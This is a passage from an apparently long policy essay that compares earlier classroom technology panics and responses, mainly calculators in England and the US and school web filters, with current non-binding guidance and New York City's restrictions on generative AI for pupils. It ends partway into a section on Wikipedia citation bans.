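# Lessons from earlier classroom technology panics for non-binding AI guidance

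## What counts as a technology panic, a ban and non-binding guidance

Since the 1970s, education authorities (the national ministries, state departments and city school systems that set rules for many schools) have had to decide what to do about pocket calculators, the web, mobile phones, classroom screens and, from late 2022, chatbots. Each alarmed many parents, teachers and politicians when it arrived, and officials responded with measures ranging from Acts of Parliament to leaflets. For generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code on request, they have so far mostly issued advice, which carries no legal penalty. The older cases offer some of the best evidence on whether such advice changes what happens in classrooms and on when to issue it.

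New York City, which has the largest US school system, has gone through several of these responses in under four years. In January 2023 its education department blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks, citing "negative impacts on student learning" and doubts about safety and accuracy, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks*. Four months later the schools chancellor, Banks, changed course. He wrote in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard* (2023) that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked the technology's potential, though he still thought the early caution was justified. Taitt noted in *No AI until high school* that the city's March 2026 guidance set no age limits. In September 2026 a new mayor and chancellor barred pupils up to eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14, from generative AI. The order covers nearly 600,000 children for one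 school year, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026).

### Official instruments and who can issue them

Journalists called the 2023 measure a ban, as in Bloomberg Law's *NYC Public Schools Allow ChatGPT Use After ‘Knee-Jerk’ Ban* (2023). Banks did not fully accept the word, writing that the city had put ChatGPT on a list of restricted sites that also included YouTube and Netflix, and that schools could request access. Chalkbeat pointed out at the time that pupils could still use it on their own phones and at home. "Block" is the better word, because the authority switches off access on school networks and devices but does not affect use at home. A ban is a rule that forbids a technology, and any description of one needs to include where or when it applies, since a ban in examinations is very different from a ban in lessons or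 on the whole school site. A moratorium is a ban that officials announce as temporary while they gather evidence or write rules.

Other instruments forbid nothing. The weakest is a spoken statement. A minister who condemns a device in an interview changes no rule, though headteachers may well act on the remark. Next is written non-binding guidance, which lawyers also call soft law. It includes frameworks, toolkits and model policies that a school may ignore without legal penalty. Breaking a voluntary agreement carries no legal penalty either, but the people who have to carry it out have agreed to it, as Dutch school organisations did over mobile phones in 2023.

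In England, statutory guidance falls between advice and law. A ministry issues it under an Act of Parliament, and schools must have regard to it, which means they may depart from it only with good reason. Non-statutory guidance from the same ministry can look identical but imposes no such duty. England's 2024 guidance on mobile phones was non-statutory. Laws passed by a parliament or legislature are the most binding, and schools must follow them even if their heads disagree.

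Advice can also gain force from levers such as examination rules, inspection, money and training. Whatever a ministry recommends about calculators, for example, teachers will notice whether the examination board allows them in exams. Two pieces of guidance with the same wording can have quite different prospects if only one has a lever behind it.

Who may issue a ban or non-binding guidance depends on how a country runs its schools. France is a standard example of a centralised system. England's is mixed, since ministers write national rules while headteachers set much of the daily policy. In the United States, states and local districts hold most of the power.

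| Instrument | Issuer in a centralised system | Issuer in a decentralised system |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Minister or head of government | Governor, mayor, local superintendent |
| Non-binding guidance | National ministry | State department, city school system, professional association |
| Voluntary agreement | Ministry, with national bodies for schools, teachers and parents | State or district, with its own unions and school boards |
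| Statutory guidance | Ministry, under an Act | State department, where state law provides for it |
| Administrative ban or block | Ministry, or the individual school where heads have that power | City or district school system |
| Law | National parliament | State legislature; Congress mostly through conditions on money |

Professional associations matter more in decentralised systems than one might expect. American mathematics teachers looked to their association for guidance on calculators, and its 2000 standards left the decision to the individual teacher. In *Once It Was Pocket Calculators Altering the Teaching of Math*, Everill (2025) interprets this partly as a concession to how local American education is. Decentralisation also makes policies easier to study, because researchers can compare districts that choose differently in the same year. When a national law takes effect everywhere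 at once, they can do little more than compare results before and after.

One authority can also use several instruments at once. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* states that pupil-facing generative AI is "not permitted" up to eighth grade, but only recommends that individual screen time not exceed 30 minutes a day in grades three to five and 45 minutes in grades six to eight. The same page refers parents to a chancellor's regulation on data privacy, a state law that binds software vendors, and federal privacy statutes. Readers can confuse these instruments. Taitt, writing just before the announcement, described the recommended screen-time figures as "strict new limits".

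### Moral panics and the Sisyphean cycle

The "panic" in "technology panic" comes from the sociologist Stanley Cohen, whose book *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972) is about the British reaction to the mods and rockers, two youth groups of the 1960s. In a moral panic, concern rises quickly about a person, group or thing that people see as a threat to shared values. The threat is portrayed in a stylised, stereotyped way. Editors, clergy, politicians and other respected figures denounce it and propose remedies. Sooner or later, it fades from view or changes form. Most panics concern people with little power, such as children, immigrants or women, and the critics rarely think they are in danger themselves.

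In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Orben (2020) defines a technology panic as a time when the general population worries intensely about a particular technology. The term does not imply that the worry is mistaken. Orben's opening example is a 1941 article by the paediatrician Mary Preston, who had studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and judged more than half of them severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Preston compared their listening to an alcoholic's drinking. Orben remarks that parents today would be delighted if radio plays replaced phones.

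Cohen's theory explains the alarm, but Orben thought it left out the politicians and scientists who keep the alarm recurring. She therefore proposed a four-stage cycle named after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll a boulder uphill for ever.

A panic begins when a device spreads quickly (Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million in 1940) and takes up a visible share of children's time. People then connect it with a worrying trend of the day, such as delinquency or teenage depression. Orben attributes much of this to technological determinism, the belief that technology drives social change and that society can do little to steer it. In one survey she cites, 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop.

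Politicians get involved next, because they gain by appearing to defend children against an industry, and a new gadget is an easier target than poverty or bad schools. They also hand the search for answers to scientists by commissioning and funding studies, which Orben calls political outsourcing. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. Orben writes that his work was instrumental in bringing about restrictive legislation, and that adolescent aggression remained a major problem afterwards.

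Researchers then repeat earlier work. They first ask whether the new device harms children in general. Later they ask which children and what content, and eventually whether troubled children seek out the device in the first place. Film researchers were considering age, sex and past experience by 1933, and radio researchers were considering age by 1941. Little of this work carried over because they had organised it around a device rather than a theory of how media affect people, so the next group began again with the broad question.

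In the last stage of a panic, the evidence comes too late to guide policy, and people start worrying about a newer technology instead. Orben argues that most panics end this way, without being resolved.

Orben's argument is conceptual and rests on well-chosen examples rather than a count of panics, and one of the examples fits it badly. A British study of 1961 had already found that television did not make children more aggressive or dominate their lives. American critics still blamed television for decades, and a government task force named it a major contributor to violence. The research was not slow, but influential people set it aside, and faster research would not have changed that. Orben's cases are also mostly about leisure at home. A school can decide which technology to allow in, and it tests its pupils regularly, so an education authority is in a rather better position to learn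 from a new device than a worried parent was in 1941.

### Four questions for every case

Any official response to a classroom technology can be assessed by whether practice changed, whether officials reversed the rule, whether the fear came true, and whether the timing was right. These need separate answers because a rule can change what pupils do even if the fear behind it was baseless.

A change in practice is a measured difference in what teachers and pupils do, and policy documents cannot show one. ABC News' *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students* (2026) reports that at least 37 American states have official AI guidance, but that figure is not evidence of what happens in lessons. Better evidence comes from surveys before and after a rule takes effect, classroom observation and network records, all of which are far stronger when schools without the rule provide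 a comparison. Self-reports need particular care because pupils under a ban have a reason to hide their use. Network records can also miss use, since a block can cut traffic at school to nothing while pupils still write their homework with a chatbot at home.

Official texts and dates don't always show whether a ban was reversed. A moratorium that expires on schedule has not been reversed, and a ban can remain official policy long after teachers stop applying it. The reasons for a reversal also matter. When Banks explained the end of New York's block, he described talks with technology companies and with teachers who were already using AI, but he offered no measurement of the block's effect on learning. A reversal on those grounds shows that officials changed their minds, but not that they had been wrong.

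A fear can be tested only if it is stated as a claim that could prove false, such as "Pupils who use calculators will get worse at mental arithmetic" rather than "childhood is at stake". Orben recommends that researchers name the specific use of the technology, the children concerned and the period over which they expect an effect. They should also report the size of the effect and consider whether the influence might run the other way. Education researchers usually give effect sizes in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out pupils' scores are. A gain of 0.1 SD would take a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Calibration is how closely a fear matches, in size and kind, the harm that researchers later measure. Kind matters because adults may worry about cheating when the larger harm is pupils getting less practice at writing.

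Some official fears are really arguments about the burden of proof. Announcing the 2026 moratorium, Mayor Zohran Mamdani told reporters that he had seen no study, apart from industry-sponsored ones, showing that AI benefits pupils in elementary and middle school (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). This is the precautionary principle, under which the promoter of a technology must show that it is safe or useful before others accept it. Orben finds the principle extreme because it attends to harms and neglects benefits. That objection seems weaker for a one-year pause in the lower grades, where children probably forgo little benefit, than for a restriction on a whole society.

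Timing is the hardest of the four to judge. David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, nobody knows its effects well enough to design sensible controls. By the time the harm is visible, society has arranged itself around the technology, and control has become "very difficult, expensive and slow". To judge a rule's timing, one needs to know when most pupils had the device, when the rule was made, when decent evidence appeared and how easily officials could have changed the rule afterwards. Collingridge advised preferring choices that are easy to correct. Orben adds that one group of researchers should recommend policy early while another monitors the result. By this standard, a rule can be well timed even if it comes before the evidence, provided that somebody is measuring its effects and it is easy to undo.

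### Remembered panics and invented quotations

People who argue from past panics usually choose the ones they remember. *AI Can Transform the Classroom Just Like the Calculator*, an opinion article in Scientific American, cites a mid-1970s magazine survey in which 72% of respondents, mostly teachers and mathematicians, opposed giving seventh graders calculators. The article argues that mathematics teaching survived, so schools should welcome AI too, and states that "History supports this view."

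Everill answers that this is survivorship bias. Once a technology has caught on, its success looks inevitable and its critics look foolish. Devices that schools bought and then abandoned produce no such stories about foolish critics. The calculator also succeeded partly because of its critics. Teachers wanted a limited machine that would not undercut basic skills, and Texas Instruments built its business on supplying one, so the fear helped produce the success that now makes it look silly. People can also misremember in the other direction, since fears that come true tend to be remembered as foresight rather than panic. Official records are fullest for technologies that officials acted on, which leaves out those that entered schools without objection.

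Socrates did not say that children "now love luxury" and have bad manners, though the quotation is a well-known piece of evidence for the idea that panic is eternal. Quote Investigator (2010), a website that traces quotations, found the source in a 1907 Cambridge dissertation by Kenneth John Freeman, who was summarising ancient complaints about the young in his own words. Others later altered the wording slightly, and by 1922 a Californian newspaper was crediting it to Socrates. Plato's *Phaedrus* does contain an ancient worry about a learning technology, in Socrates' story of an Egyptian king who predicts that writing will make people forgetful.

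The quotation that appears most often in arguments about classroom technology is invented. "Students today depend on paper too much" supposedly comes from a principals' publication of 1815, whose author also laments that pupils cannot clean a slate properly. *Students Today Depend on Paper Too Much* (LaCapria, 2019) traces the line to the Fall 1978 issue of the *MATYC Journal*, a periodical for mathematics teachers at two-year colleges, published when cheap calculators were reaching classrooms. It was one of a set of quotations dated from 1703 to 1950, in which each complaint laments the loss of the tool that the previous one had criticised, and the last blames the ballpoint pen for ruining education. The journal's humour columnist, Gene Zirkel of Nassau Community College, later confirmed that he had made them up. A blogger had grown suspicious of the 1815 line in 2014 because its sentences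 were too short and informal for the period, and because most boys in Boston's Revolutionary-era public schools had learned handwriting with ink and paper, not slates. Zirkel had not meant to deceive anyone, but a newspaper was printing his jokes as genuine by 1988, and thousands of Facebook users have shared the 1815 line since.

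## Pocket calculators in English and American schools

Complaints that pupils can no longer do arithmetic are older than the pocket calculator, and some of the old quotations are genuine. *Mathematics counts* (Cockcroft, 1982) reprinted a school inspector's complaint of 1876 that arithmetic results were worse than ever before, and a 1925 account of employers surprised that young people could not do simple sums. W. H. Cockcroft, a university vice-chancellor, chaired the government committee on mathematics teaching in England and Wales that produced the report. The committee first met in 1978, a few years after calculator prices had begun to fall steeply. By the time it reported, many pupils could borrow a calculator at home.

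### The Cockcroft report and the guide for primary schools

The committee received written evidence from 930 people and organisations, and their views on calculators ranged from enthusiasm to alarm. One correspondent wanted mathematics taught "using one's loaf and not a calculator". The main public fear, which the committee called understandable, was that children who used calculators too early would never calculate fluently or remember basic number facts with confidence. But the committee judged from a considerable number of American studies that calculators had not harmed basic computation, and it wanted teachers and the public to know this. It noticed that many correspondents thought calculators were far more common in schools than they were. Many secondary mathematics teachers discouraged or forbade them, and very many primary classrooms did not use them at all.

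The committee said that every secondary school should have enough calculators by 1985 at the latest. Examination boards should by then assume that every candidate had one, though they might keep some papers calculator-free to test simple calculation. Some boards still forbade calculators altogether, often on the grounds that candidates who did not own one would be at a disadvantage. The committee replied that 200 calculators, enough for every pupil studying mathematics at any one time in a fairly large school, would cost at most £2,000, while equipping the same school's science, craft and home economics rooms cost at least £150,000.

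The committee gave looser advice to primary schools. It said teachers should let children use calculators "for appropriate purposes" while making sure that they learned their tables and could do straightforward sums in their heads and on paper. It admitted that there was little evidence on how to divide the work between mental, written and calculator methods, and asked for development work and training.

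In their reply to the Cockcroft report, ministers warned that national activity would have "little effect" unless local education authorities, examination boards and training institutions acted too (Hansard, 1982). In March 1985 the MP Renée Short asked what guidelines the government would issue on calculators in primary lessons and examinations. The minister, Mr Dunn, did not promise any. He replied that his department had distributed 100,000 copies of a guide to the report, which drew attention to calculators among other matters, and that a pilot project was looking into the details (Hansard, 1985). The government did fund extra mathematics advisers and advisory teachers in almost every local authority, but these grants were not specifically for calculators (Hansard, 1986).

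### Willing in principle, reluctant in class

*Who Is Being Sensible About Calculators?*, Foxman and Duffin's review of international research for the government's curriculum agency in the late 1990s, reports that a study of 19 countries in 1980–82 found calculators had a negligible influence on school mathematics. The study was too early to measure the effect of Cockcroft's advice, published in January 1982, but it shows that earlier enthusiasm had changed little. By the end of the 1970s, the main American association of mathematics teachers had recommended calculators, and some English educators expected the standard written methods of calculation to decline or even die out. International reports on the study did not appear until the end of the 1980s, so Foxman and Duffin suspect that few people realised at the time how small the change had been.

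After 1982 calculators became much easier to find in English primary and secondary schools, but teachers made little use of them. Surveys in England, Australia and Japan found that teachers, mostly in primary schools, said they supported calculators but were reluctant to use them in class. Many teachers and pupils thought using them was cheating or would weaken number skills. Cambridge Mathematics' *How does the use of calculators in primary schools affect mathematics learning?* (2017) cites a study in which 96% of teachers supported calculators in primary mathematics and 36% used them. In 1992 John Costello argued in "A Failed Revolution", an article in a British teachers' journal, that calculators had made "remarkably little impact on school mathematics". Foxman and Duffin point out that he meant the revolution never took place, not that schools had tried it and found it unsatisfactory.

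### The Calculator Aware Number project

In 1986 Hilary Shuard, who had sat on Cockcroft's committee, began a curriculum project that included Calculator Aware Number. It ran until 1992 in 15 primary schools in England and Wales (Boorman, 2015, *Should primary school children be 'calculator aware' or 'calculator beware'?*). Children had calculators to explore from the age of six. Their teachers concentrated on mental calculation, for instance by breaking numbers into convenient parts, and did not teach the standard written methods. Many pupils met decimals and negative numbers much earlier than usual.

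The education researcher Kenneth Ruthven later compared pupils who had spent their whole primary schooling in project schools with pupils elsewhere. Hodgen, Foster and colleagues report in *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (2018) that the project pupils understood arithmetic better, were more fluent, and used mental methods more often and calculators less often. Ruthven attributed the difference to teaching, because the comparison schools drilled pupils in "quickfire calculation" and so taught them to do a mental sum at once or give up.

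Other accounts of the results are less positive. Green reports in *Calculating the difference* that at about age seven the project's pupils performed much like others, except that more of them were at the top and bottom of the range. Cambridge Mathematics found no clear long-term effect on outcomes overall. The schools in CAN had agreed to take part, and the project had no built-in assessment of pupils' progress. A similar Australian project of 1990–94 did assess progress, with comparison groups that did not use calculators, and its results were very similar.

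The project schools had support that a guide sent by post could not provide. Boorman recounts that the teachers at first found it hard to invent a new curriculum and mostly had pupils use the calculators to check answers. Over several years, they began to listen more closely to what children said about numbers and to build lessons on it. American studies of training suggest why this took time. In one, three one-day workshops made no difference to teachers' readiness to use calculators. In another, five monthly three-hour sessions changed some views, but mainly among teachers who already thought of mathematics as solving problems rather than following rules.

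Foxman and Duffin concluded that there were two proven routes to fluency with number. Schools could develop mental calculation before allowing calculators, or they could develop mental calculation and calculator use together, as CAN had done. Britain had not used either route on a wide scale. Boorman notes that even the CAN schools changed their teaching significantly once national tests arrived.

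### The national curriculum and the National Numeracy Strategy

The national curriculum, which the government introduced in 1988, gave calculators legal backing. The working group that drafted the mathematics section had proposed leaving out targets for written multiplication and division. The Secretary of State overruled the group, gave more weight to written methods and warned teachers of the calculator's "risks". Even so, the first curriculum required five-year-olds to learn to use a calculator, according to *Calculator training needed* in the teachers' magazine Tes.

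Primary teachers hardly responded to the requirement. In 1993 Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, described calculators as "neglected". Surveys found some increase in use after the curriculum came in, but from a low base. *Pupils plus calculators equal big nothing*, a Tes article, reports unpublished official research from 1996 which found that primary classrooms hardly used calculators. According to the same article, pupils could use a calculator on one paper of the national test for 11-year-olds, but most used pencil and paper, which amazed the examiners.

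The advice of the Cockcroft years probably did not fail for lack of legal force. Under the national curriculum, a legal duty and a test paper that allowed calculators had little more effect. A teacher could meet the requirement with a lesson or two, and pupils who had practised written sums every day had no reason to switch methods in an examination.

Ministers thought calculators were doing too much damage. Tes reported that the Labour government elected in 1997 asked its curriculum advisers for an urgent report on their use, particularly with five- to seven-year-olds, and appointed a Numeracy Task Force. In July 1998 the task force recommended that primary schools use calculators mainly with the oldest pupils, and never "as a prop for simple arithmetic". According to an article in Tes, the ministry's press release distorted the report on the day it came out. Talk of a ban followed. In Tes'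 *Calculator ban denounced*, one task force member said that "you can't ban anything from primary schools without legislation", and the chairman, David Reynolds, regretted the "mixed messages".

The National Numeracy Strategy, which began in English primary schools in autumn 1999, was not statutory. It set out a framework for daily mathematics lessons, and its advice on calculators followed the task force. Pupils should not rely on calculators for simple sums, but teachers could use them well to explore how numbers work. According to Green, the framework specified calculator skills only for pupils aged 9 to 11. A companion booklet advised against using calculators for sums until a child could add and subtract any two two-digit numbers mentally. In *Cool, calm calculating*, Straker gave teachers a simpler rule, to keep calculators out of arithmetic problems until pupils were 10 or 11.

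The Strategy had no legal force, but the government backed it with a test target and inspections. *The National Numeracy Strategy*, an official evaluation of its first three years, records the target that 75% of 11-year-olds should reach the expected standard in the national tests by 2002. Inspectors visited a national sample of 300 primary schools in the first year and 200 in the second. HMI's *Teaching of Calculation in Primary Schools* (2002) reported significant progress in teaching mental calculation, but "not enough good use of calculators" in lessons for 7- to 11-year-olds.

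The same non-binding document coincided with a clear change in the teaching of mental arithmetic and very little change in the use of calculators. Mental arithmetic had a place in every daily lesson, and the inspectors gave it close attention. Calculators were optional, only for the oldest pupils, and came with many warnings, so many teachers may have read the advice as a reason not to use them. However, the inspectors had no comparison group, so their findings cannot show how much of the progress was due to the Strategy.

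The Observatory for Mathematical Education (2024), a research centre at Nottingham, credits the Strategy with much of the improvement in the maths scores of English pupils aged 9 and 10, which rose from below the international average in 1995 to substantially above it in 2019. But governments also rewrote the curriculum and the tests during those 24 years.

Tes also reports how often British teachers used calculators with 10-year-olds after the 1999 changes. Only 3% used them every day and nearly 15% once or twice a week. About a third used them two or three times a term, and others "hardly ever" did. The figure that dominated the later argument came from the 2007 Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS), which compares pupils' attainment across countries. In England, 98% of pupils in the fifth year of primary school, aged 9 and 10, had teachers who allowed calculators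 in mathematics lessons. The international average was 46%, and no country in the sample had a higher share than England. This figure doesn't distinguish between teachers who used calculators twice a term and those who used them daily.

### Examination rules in England and the United States

The clearest English evidence that examination rules affect lessons comes from bans on calculators. Mycroft-Smith, in *The calculator in maths curriculum*, quotes a 1982 official report on secondary schools. Inspectors saw calculators widely used in place of mathematical tables on A-level courses, which pupils take from 16 to 18, but saw far fewer in other examination courses. Where the examination rules forbade calculators, teachers often took this to mean that pupils could not use them at any time during the course.

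The boards eventually did roughly what Cockcroft had asked. *A brief review of calculator usage in mathematics* (Grayson, 2013) found that every course for the GCSE, the main examination at 16, allowed calculators for at least half of the mathematics assessment. In the 2007 TIMSS survey, only 1% of teachers of 13- and 14-year-olds in England reported forbidding them. Calculators therefore became available to secondary pupils almost everywhere. Teaching changed more slowly, and in the 1990s Foxman and Duffin still found no carefully planned place for calculators in secondary lessons.

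Together with the primary test that pupils sat without touching their calculators, this suggests that forbidding a tool in an examination gives teachers a strong reason to keep it out of lessons, while allowing it gives them a much weaker reason to teach with it, unless the questions are difficult to answer without it.

American authorities disagreed about calculators for years. The mathematics teachers' association kept recommending them, and in 1989 called for every pupil to have access to one at all times from kindergarten. A year earlier, a writer in a leading American journal for primary mathematics teachers had concluded that calculators were as controversial as in 1975. Mycroft-Smith writes that during the 1980s some states began to require calculators in examinations and others banned them. This was an unusually good opportunity to compare lessons under opposite rules, but no one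 seems to have made that comparison.

In 1991 the College Board, which runs the SAT college entrance test, put the argument about calculators on the cover of its magazine. In *Living in a Mathematical World*, Countryman and Wilson (1991), both teachers at a school in Philadelphia, argued that calculators should be compulsory on entrance examinations. If they were optional, pupils whose families could afford better models would have an advantage. If they were compulsory, school districts would have to supply them, as they already supplied safe sports equipment. English boards had excluded calculators for the sake of pupils who did not own one, the same pupils Countryman and Wilson wanted to help by requiring them. The two teachers' own school had tried a partial ban, barring calculators from some classes and parts of some tests, but gave it up partly because pupils were wearing calculators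 on their wrists.

The College Board has since allowed calculators on the SAT. The effect on lessons is harder to establish, but a Florida study that Boorman describes suggests that teacher training can matter even when the test does not change. In the study, 17 teachers had training in using graphing calculators, which draw the graph of an equation on a small screen. Their 360 pupils scored better on the state test, which did not allow graphing calculators, than 209 pupils whose teachers had not had the training.

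### What calculators did to pupils' arithmetic

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many separate studies, have tested the fear that pupils who used calculators would be worse at calculating without them. In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies from 1969 to 1983. In 2003, Aimee Ellington combined 54, including more recent ones. Most of the studies were American, and each compared pupils taught with calculators to pupils taught without them. Hodgen and colleagues, who reviewed the evidence for the Education Endowment Foundation, an English research charity, presented the two sets of results together. A positive figure means that the pupils taught with calculators did better.

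| Outcome | Hembree and Dessart (1986), effect in SD | Ellington (2003), effect in SD |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, no calculators in the test | +0.14 (57 studies) | −0.02 (14 studies) |
| Calculation, calculators in the test | +0.64 (29 studies) | +0.32 (19 studies) |
| Problem solving | +0.20 (33 studies) | +0.22 (12 studies) |
| Attitude to mathematics | +0.19 (56 studies) | +0.20 (12 studies) |

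The top row is direct evidence on whether calculators damage arithmetic. An effect of −0.02 SD is practically zero, and +0.14 SD is small. Pupils taught with calculators therefore did not do measurably worse when they had to work without them, and may have done slightly better. The large effects in the next row are less surprising, because those pupils could use a tool in the test that they had practised with. An education authority worried about arithmetic should give that row little weight.

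The one exception to the reassuring results is the American fourth grade, when children are 9 or 10. Hembree and Dessart found an effect of −0.15 SD there, which would move an average pupil down to about the 44th percentile. The finding rests on only seven studies, but it is statistically significant, and children at that age are still mastering written methods. They also found an effect of −0.11 SD for low-attaining pupils, but this could be due to chance. They concluded that calculators were generally beneficial but might not suit every time, place and subject.

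International data show a similar pattern by age. Jeremy Hodgen, the lead author of the 2018 review, had earlier analysed the 2007 TIMSS results. Among 9- and 10-year-olds, countries that allowed unrestricted calculator use scored significantly lower than those that restricted or banned it. Among 13- and 14-year-olds, countries with unrestricted use scored higher than those with bans. Countries differ in too many other ways for this to establish cause, but it agrees with the fourth-grade result. A five-year English study found that pupils who had calculators rarely or on most days did worse than those in between, though this may partly reflect which teachers chose which approach.

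The fear of calculators was too large and too general. England's number scores were already low in the international study of the early 1980s, before most schools had calculators, so calculators cannot have caused the original problem. Number scores fell between 1982 and 1987 while calculators spread, but the pupils who scored highest tended to have the most experience with them. Foxman and Duffin suggest this may be because better-off families were more likely to own a calculator.

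Parents in the 1970s worried about how well their children would calculate as adults, and that question remains open. Most of the studies that Ellington pooled tested pupils immediately after the lessons, and too few tested them again later to show whether skills had lasted. The CAN follow-up is more relevant because it covered a whole primary education, and its findings were neutral to favourable.

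According to the review, calculators helped most when teachers combined them with mental and written methods and taught pupils to estimate an answer first and to decide when a calculator was worth using. Hodgen and colleagues recommend that primary teachers use calculators, but not every day, and that secondary pupils have more frequent, unrestricted access.

### Removing calculators from the tests in 2014

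In England, by contrast, the schools minister Nick Gibb announced a review of calculators in primary schools in November 2011, arguing that children were "reaching for a gadget" for simple sums. The Department for Education's *Use of calculators in primary schools to be reviewed* (2011) argues that pupils who do not know their tables cannot cope with quadratic equations later. It reports that a fifth of 11-year-olds had missed the expected level in mathematics that year. Ofsted had studied 20 successful primary schools, and most of the best introduced calculators only at the very top of the school, to check answers pupils had worked out by hand. Massachusetts, Singapore and Hong Kong, whose pupils outperformed England's, told their schools not to use calculators as a replacement for basic skills.

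The review concluded in June 2012 that schools should introduce calculators only near the end of primary school, and only for pupils who were secure in written and mental arithmetic. The new national curriculum of 2013 adopted nearly the same wording. In November 2012 the education minister Elizabeth Truss announced that the mathematics tests for 11-year-olds would no longer allow calculators from 2014. She openly intended the change to affect lessons, and Truss (2012) explained in *2012 Comments on Using Calculators in Exams* that removing calculators would "reduce the dependency on them in the classroom".

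The evidence for that dependency was weak. WiredGov's *Government bans calculators in tests for 11-year-olds* (2012), a summary of the official announcement, calls English 10-year-olds "among the highest users of calculators in the world" based on the 98% figure, which measures permission to use calculators, not how often pupils used them. Inspectors had complained in 2002 of too little good use, although habits could have changed over the next decade. The ministers' figure was also five years old. Grayson notes that the 2011 round of TIMSS left out the questions on calculators, so there was no newer one.

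The foreign comparisons did not prove much either. *Will banning calculators raise maths performance?* (2012), by the independent fact-checking organisation Full Fact, confirmed the 98% and 46% figures but found no simple link between restricting calculators and attainment. Hungary and Slovenia restricted calculators far more than average and ranked 29th and 20th in the international PISA tests of 15-year-olds, while New Zealand, which was permissive, ranked 13th. Grayson found that calculator use among 9- and 10-year-olds in Hong Kong, one of the ministers' own models, had risen significantly between 2003 and 2007.

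Ministers did not use the best evidence available. The fourth-grade result and Hodgen's analysis of TIMSS both give some support to holding calculators back until about age 10, but not to removing them from a test that pupils take at 11. Moderate use was also associated with better results than rare use, which is evidence against keeping calculators out of lessons.

Christine Blower of the National Union of Teachers called the decision "a retrograde step" (BBC News, *Government bans calculators from primary maths tests*). In May 2014, as pupils sat the first tests under the new rule, academics from Oxford, Cambridge and King's College London also criticised the ban (Tes, *Banning calculators in primary schools a ‘backward step’, academics warn*, 2014). Anne Watson of Oxford argued that pupils who regularly used calculators in lessons scored as well or better in tests taken without them. The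 meta-analyses support her claim for most ages, but not for the fourth grade.

Later that year the National Foundation for Educational Research, a British research organisation, published a more direct test of dependency on calculators (Stacey, 2014, *Subtracting calculators from maths tests doesn’t add up*). It converted one of its own calculator tests for 9- and 10-year-olds to a non-calculator paper, gave it to a large representative sample, and compared the results with those of pupils of equivalent ability who had taken the test with calculators two years before. The pupils without calculators scored slightly higher on average and did significantly worse on only two of the 30 questions.

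Stacey took this as a sign that the fear of dependency was largely unfounded and that the new rule might be a step backwards. The result is evidence against the ministers' fear, but it is weaker evidence against their rule, since these pupils managed well without a calculator. One group also took the test before Truss's announcement and the other after it, and some teachers may already have been giving written methods more time.

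The rule was still in force in 2017, when Mycroft-Smith contrasted it with the calculator papers that the same children would sit at 16. In 2015 Boorman thought it plausible that primary teachers would use calculators less. However, no published survey appears to compare how often English primary classes used calculators before and after 2014, so the rule's effect on lessons is unknown.

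## The web and Wikipedia: filters, citation bans and source checklists

A school can lock calculators away until a lesson needs them, but access to the web was harder to control because the same connection gave pupils encyclopedias, pornography, propaganda and unintentional errors. Education authorities and universities responded by filtering the web, limiting what students could cite and advising them on how to judge a website.

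### Filters in American and English schools

Congress passed the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) in 2000 in response to concerns about children's access to obscene or harmful material, according to *Children’s Internet Protection Act (CIPA)*, a guide from the FCC, the federal communications regulator. Under the Act, schools and libraries that want discounts on internet access and related services through the federal E-rate programme must certify that they enforce an internet safety policy and block or filter certain images, for adults as well as minors. The Act does not require other schools to filter. USAC, which administers the discounts, still lists the certification requirement in *CIPA*.

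Schools could ignore the calculator advice of the 1980s without losing money, but a school that refuses to filter the web loses E-rate discounts on certain services. Bocher (2017), writing for the American Library Association, reported that some libraries were reviewing whether to take part in the E-rate at all, because accepting those discounts would require them to comply with CIPA. Schools that depend on the discounts presumably have less choice.

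A certificate confirms that a school has a filter, but not whether the filter blocks the right things or what pupils learn from using a filtered network. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate in England, looked into both. In 2007 the government asked the psychologist Tanya Byron to review the risks that children face from the internet and video games, and after her report it asked Ofsted to evaluate how well schools taught safe use. For *The safe use of new technologies* (2010), inspectors visited 35 state schools between April and July 2009. The schools varied in size, type and region, but none had failed its previous inspection.

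Thirteen of the 35 schools had "locked down" systems, in which staff had to unblock almost every site before a pupil could use it. "Managed" systems blocked fewer sites and left more to pupils' judgement. Locked-down systems kept pupils safe at school, but older pupils at two of the schools told inspectors that they often spent a long time on research only to find the relevant sites blocked, and had to ask a teacher or technician to unblock them. Pupils in schools with managed systems knew more about staying safe. The inspectors considered pupils with locked-down systems more vulnerable overall, because they had little practice at judging risk before they used the open web elsewhere. Byron had compared this to a child who always holds a parent's hand to cross the road, and who is safe but may never learn to cross alone.

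All five schools that the inspectors rated outstanding for online safety used managed systems, and Ofsted recommended that other schools move towards them. If the type of filter had made no difference, there would have been roughly an 8% chance that none of the five was among the 13 locked-down schools. The pattern is suggestive, but the inspectors already regarded taking responsibility as part of online safety, so a locked-down school would have struggled to earn the top rating. Well-run schools may also have been more willing to trust their pupils. The evidence on over-blocking comes from pupils at two schools, so it shows that over-blocking happened but not how common it was.

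Teachers in one local authority taught children to "think before you click" by asking, before they opened a site, who had written the material and whether anybody could alter it. Wikipedia was by then the best-known site that anybody could alter.

### Wikipedia at Middlebury College and in English coursework

Half a dozen students in Neil Waters's Japanese history class at Middlebury College wrote in an exam that the Jesuits had supported the 17th-century Shimabara Rebellion, though the few Jesuits in Japan at the time were in hiding. Waters found that the students had picked up the claim from Wikipedia while cramming, as Noam Cohen (2007) reported in *A History Department Bans Citing Wikipedia as a Research Source*. His colleagues had been noticing Wikipedia citations in student papers for about a year.

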